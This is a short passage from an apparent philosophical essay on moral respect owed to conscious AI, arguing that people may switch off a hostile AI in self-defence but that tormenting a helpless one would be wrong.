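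Moral respect of this kind does not increase with ability, so we would owe a conscious superintelligence no more of it than we owe a child. But we could owe this respect even to the hostile AI. People would be entitled to switch that AI off to save themselves, as they may fight off a human attacker, but tormenting it for fun once it was helpless would be wrong.
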